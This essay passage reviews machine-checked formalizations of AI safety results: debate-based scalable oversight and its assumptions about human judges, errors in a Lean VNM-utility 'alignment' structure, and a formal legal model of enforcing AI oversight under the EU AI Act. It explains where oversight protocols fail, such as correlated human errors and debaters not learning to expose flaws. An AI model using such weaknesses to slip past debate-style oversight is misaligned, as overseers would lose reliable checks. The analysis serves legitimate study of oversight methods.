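According to the theorem, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when the right answer is yes, whatever Bob does. When the right answer is no, the same is true of an honest Bob, whatever Alice does.

The formal write-up lists these figures as completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5, which confused the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who asked whether they were marks out of five. Irving replied that both are probabilities of success and only need to exceed 1/2. But the paper defines soundness as the highest probability that the judge accepts a wrong answer, which has to be below 1/2. A soundness of 3/5 in Irving's sense is 2/5 in the paper's. The Lean theorem is fine, but someone who looked up "soundness" in the paper would misread the theorem.

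A success rate of 3/5 is low, but a majority vote over about 130 debates would be right roughly 99% of the time.

The theorem also needs an assumption about how much small errors matter. If every probability in the computation is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer may be off by at most Kδ, for some fixed K. Vera has to estimate a probability accurately enough that errors she can't detect won't change the outcome, so the number of human judgements she needs grows roughly with K². This number doesn't depend directly on the length of the argument, but K might. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 1,000 clauses are, and people accept each one almost every time. Small errors in the 1,000 probabilities then add up, K is about 1,000, and Vera needs an enormous number of judgements. (The paper has a separate, cheaper protocol for questions that people always answer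 the same way.)

The project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, explains how the Lean version differs from the paper. The Lean version covers correctness but not memory use, and it measures time only by counting requests for human judgement. It also assumes slightly less about K, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

### What the debate theorem leaves out about people

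Both the paper and the Lean code model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no. Each question has a fixed probability of getting a yes, and every answer is independent of the others. The theorem guarantees that the debate usually reaches the answer that the full computation would have reached with the same human judgements, even if those judgements are bad.

Suppose 90% of people would overlook a certain loophole in a contract. The oracle then answers "no loophole" 90% of the time, and an honest debater has to defend that probability. The theorem still holds when the loophole is accepted. Independence is also a strong assumption. If each answer is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 independent answers is right about 98% of the time, but if all 101 people make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

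Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the further limitation that the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could check with enough time. The theorem also shows only that a winning honest strategy exists, not that two neural networks trained against each other will learn it. In the paper's plan for using a trained system, no human takes part and Alice's answer is trusted unless Bob points out a flaw, so the plan depends on Bob having learned to do that.

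According to the paper's abstract, the protocols can "verify the alignment of stochastic AI systems", but the Lean theorem establishes much less than that. Irving (2023) was more modest when announcing the formalization in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling the theorem fairly simple and the paper a baby step.

Later work tries to weaken the assumptions about people. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and aims for debates in which the winning argument survives such errors. In a comment on it, Wei Dai objects that experiments can't establish ε, because many of the questions we want people to judge have no known right answer to compare with.

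A newer protocol, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), has a similar difficulty. According to *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, one of its guarantees relies on each smaller claim having independent pieces of evidence, and the protocol's designers accept that this "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles". Someone could formalize either result by adding its assumption as a hypothesis, but people would still have to decide whether to believe the assumption.

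### Preferences that rule out having a preference

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns an agent choosing between lotteries, such as a 70% chance of a car and a 30% chance of a bicycle. If the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) gives a machine-checked proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean version and applies it to AI alignment.

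One of the axioms, continuity, has a serious error in the printed version. Write p ≽ q if the agent likes p at least as much as q, and p ≻ q if it likes p strictly more. Li's axiom is that if p ≽ q, q ≽ r and p ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q, and another is strictly worse:

mix(p, r, α) ≻ q ≻ mix(p, r, β), with α and β strictly between 0 and 1

The usual axiom applies only when p ≻ q ≻ r, but Li's also applies when q is the same as p. Suppose an agent prefers a car to a bicycle, and let p and q both be a guaranteed car and r a guaranteed bicycle. Li's axiom then requires some gamble between the car and the bicycle to be strictly better than the guaranteed car. But independence, another of the four axioms, makes every such gamble strictly worse. The same argument works for any two lotteries, so an agent that satisfies all of Li's axioms can't strictly prefer any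 lottery to another.

The main theorem is still true, but it covers only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant utility function represents their preferences. The theorem would pass a vacuity test, because such agents exist mathematically. A sanity lemma with an ordinary agent, one that prefers a car to a bicycle, would have exposed the problem. Li reports having implemented utility-based preferences and "checked that they satisfy all axioms", but the code printed for this check covers only independence, and a proof of continuity would have failed.

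### Are the alignment properties proved or assumed?

Li's application to AI defines a structure called `AlignedAIPreferences`. A structure in Lean is like a form with fields to fill in. Some fields hold data, such as a utility function, and others hold proofs that the data has certain properties. Anyone who claims that an AI system is aligned in this sense has to supply the proofs. These are two of the fields:

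```lean
deferencePrinciple : ∀ p q : Lottery X,
  (∀ r : Lottery X, humanPrefs p r → humanPrefs q r) → pref p q
safetyConstraint : ∀ p : Lottery X, ∀ x : X,
  isCatastrophic x → p.val x > 0 → ∃ q, pref q p
```

So deference and safety are part of the definition of "aligned", and Li doesn't prove them for any AI system. The structure also includes the four axioms, including continuity, so an AI system counts as aligned only if it is indifferent between all options, even catastrophic ones. Any such system qualifies, regardless of what people want.

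Correcting the continuity axiom would not be enough, because both of these fields also have errors. `deferencePrinciple` is backwards. According to Li's explanation, the AI should prefer p to q if people prefer p to everything they prefer q to. The code swaps p and q in the condition, so if people prefer tea to coffee, the AI must like coffee at least as much as tea. With a corrected continuity axiom, an AI whose preferences were the exact opposite of ours would satisfy the principle, and one that shared our preferences would violate it.

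`safetyConstraint` is meant to make the AI avoid catastrophes. It requires that for any lottery p with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery q that the AI ranks at least as high as p. But q can be p itself, so every AI satisfies the constraint, including one that ranks catastrophe above every other outcome. Li writes that `safetyConstraint` establishes "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes", but the code contains no bound.

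Requiring q to be strictly better would help, but not enough. An AI might like tea best, catastrophe second and coffee least. It would pass the stricter test because it always prefers tea to a risk of catastrophe, but it would choose catastrophe if the only alternative were coffee.

The other alignment properties are in a similar state:

| Property | How the printed code handles it | What this amounts to |
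|---|---|---|
| The AI defers to human preferences | Assumed in a definition | The condition is backwards |
| The AI avoids catastrophes | Assumed in a definition | Every AI satisfies it |
| The AI maximises expected utility | Assumed in a definition | The user must supply the proof |
| Learned rewards give rational preferences | Added as an axiom | The axiom is false |
| Exploration stays safe | Assumed in a definition | Depends on a safety score that the user chooses |
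| Code can extract a utility function | Placeholder | Every outcome gets a utility of 0 |

The axiom about learned rewards is the most serious problem. It states that if a reward model fits a consistent, nonempty set of comparisons, its preferences are complete (it can rank any two lotteries) and transitive. The text uses the words "we prove" for this claim, but the code only declares it as an `axiom`.

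By default, the code bases each model's preference relation on its utility function, but a user can replace that relation. Suppose the data contains one comparison, a over b, and a user supplies a model whose only preference is a over b. The model fits the data, but its preferences aren't complete, because it doesn't rank b as equal to itself. The axiom implies that they are complete, and this contradiction makes it possible to prove any statement.

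An easy fix would be to always derive the preference relation from the utility function. The relation would then be complete and transitive because real numbers are ordered, and no assumption about the data would be necessary. There is no sign that the main utility theorem uses this axiom, and running `#print axioms` would settle the question. But that command would not list the assumptions in `AlignedAIPreferences`, because Lean treats the fields of a structure as part of a definition.

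In the section on safe exploration, the only lemma restates one of the definition's fields, and the code has no theorem about regret, although the section's title mentions bounded regret. In the final example, a comment lists utilities of 0.85, 0.72 and 0.65 for three companies' shares, but the function that is supposed to compute them returns 0 for everything, and the line that would run it is commented out. Still, 0 is a correct answer under Li's axioms, because they allow only indifferent agents.

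### A verified layer of a legal argument

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on AI governance, specifies much more carefully which part of its argument is machine-checked. The EU's AI Act requires people to be able to oversee and override high-risk AI systems, but customers can't easily see whether a provider has kept that ability. A provider could make its promise of oversight believable by agreeing to pay a large penalty if its oversight fails. But courts may refuse to enforce penalties far above the actual loss unless they see a legitimate interest to protect.

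Bauer's model has a feedback loop. If people expect courts to enforce larger penalties, promises of real oversight become more informative, which gives courts more reason to enforce those penalties. Let m be the penalty that people expect courts to enforce, as a multiple of the loss, and D(m) the multiple that results from this expectation. An equilibrium is a fixed point, where D(m) = m. There is always one at m = 1, where the penalty only compensates for the loss. Bauer's figures for England give another at m = 4, with a threshold between them at m = 1.77. Expectations above the threshold rise towards 4, and those below it fall to 1.

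The Lean file proves 17 theorems, without using even Lean's standard axioms. The most important for the paper's argument is irreversibility. Let w be a watershed, so that D(w) = w, and suppose m has fallen to w or below. If a later rule D′ is never more generous than D, and D gives larger results for larger inputs, then

D′(m) ≤ D(m) ≤ D(w) = w

so m stays at or below w. Repeating the step gives the same result for every later period. In the model, a temporary loss of insurance can therefore push a market below the watershed, and restoring the insurance afterwards won't bring it back.

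The Lean proof doesn't establish that England has such a watershed. The theorem still holds with w = 1 if compensation is the only fixed point, but then it means only that a market already at compensation stays there. Bauer lists the parts that are not formalized, including the condition for a second equilibrium, the tipping points and the recovery times. The figure of 1.77 depends on numbers calibrated from legal sources and earlier papers. The model also assumes that courts would recognise the ability to oversee AI as a legitimate interest, and Bauer knows of no decided case that supports this.

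The claim of irreversibility has limits even within the model. Bauer notes that the theorem doesn't apply if failures become easier to prove in court, because the later rule could then be more generous than the original. Random changes in expectations could also move a market back across the watershed, though this might take a very long time.

A widely used library of definitions for agents and preferences would probably have exposed the error in Li's continuity axiom. *lunatic at large s shortform* notes that Mathlib contains almost no game theory and urges people to start formalizing the open questions in alignment theory. Economists have begun to fill part of this gap. Bauer cites a 2026 Lean library for game theory, mechanism design and social choice, and a separate project that formalized twenty research papers.
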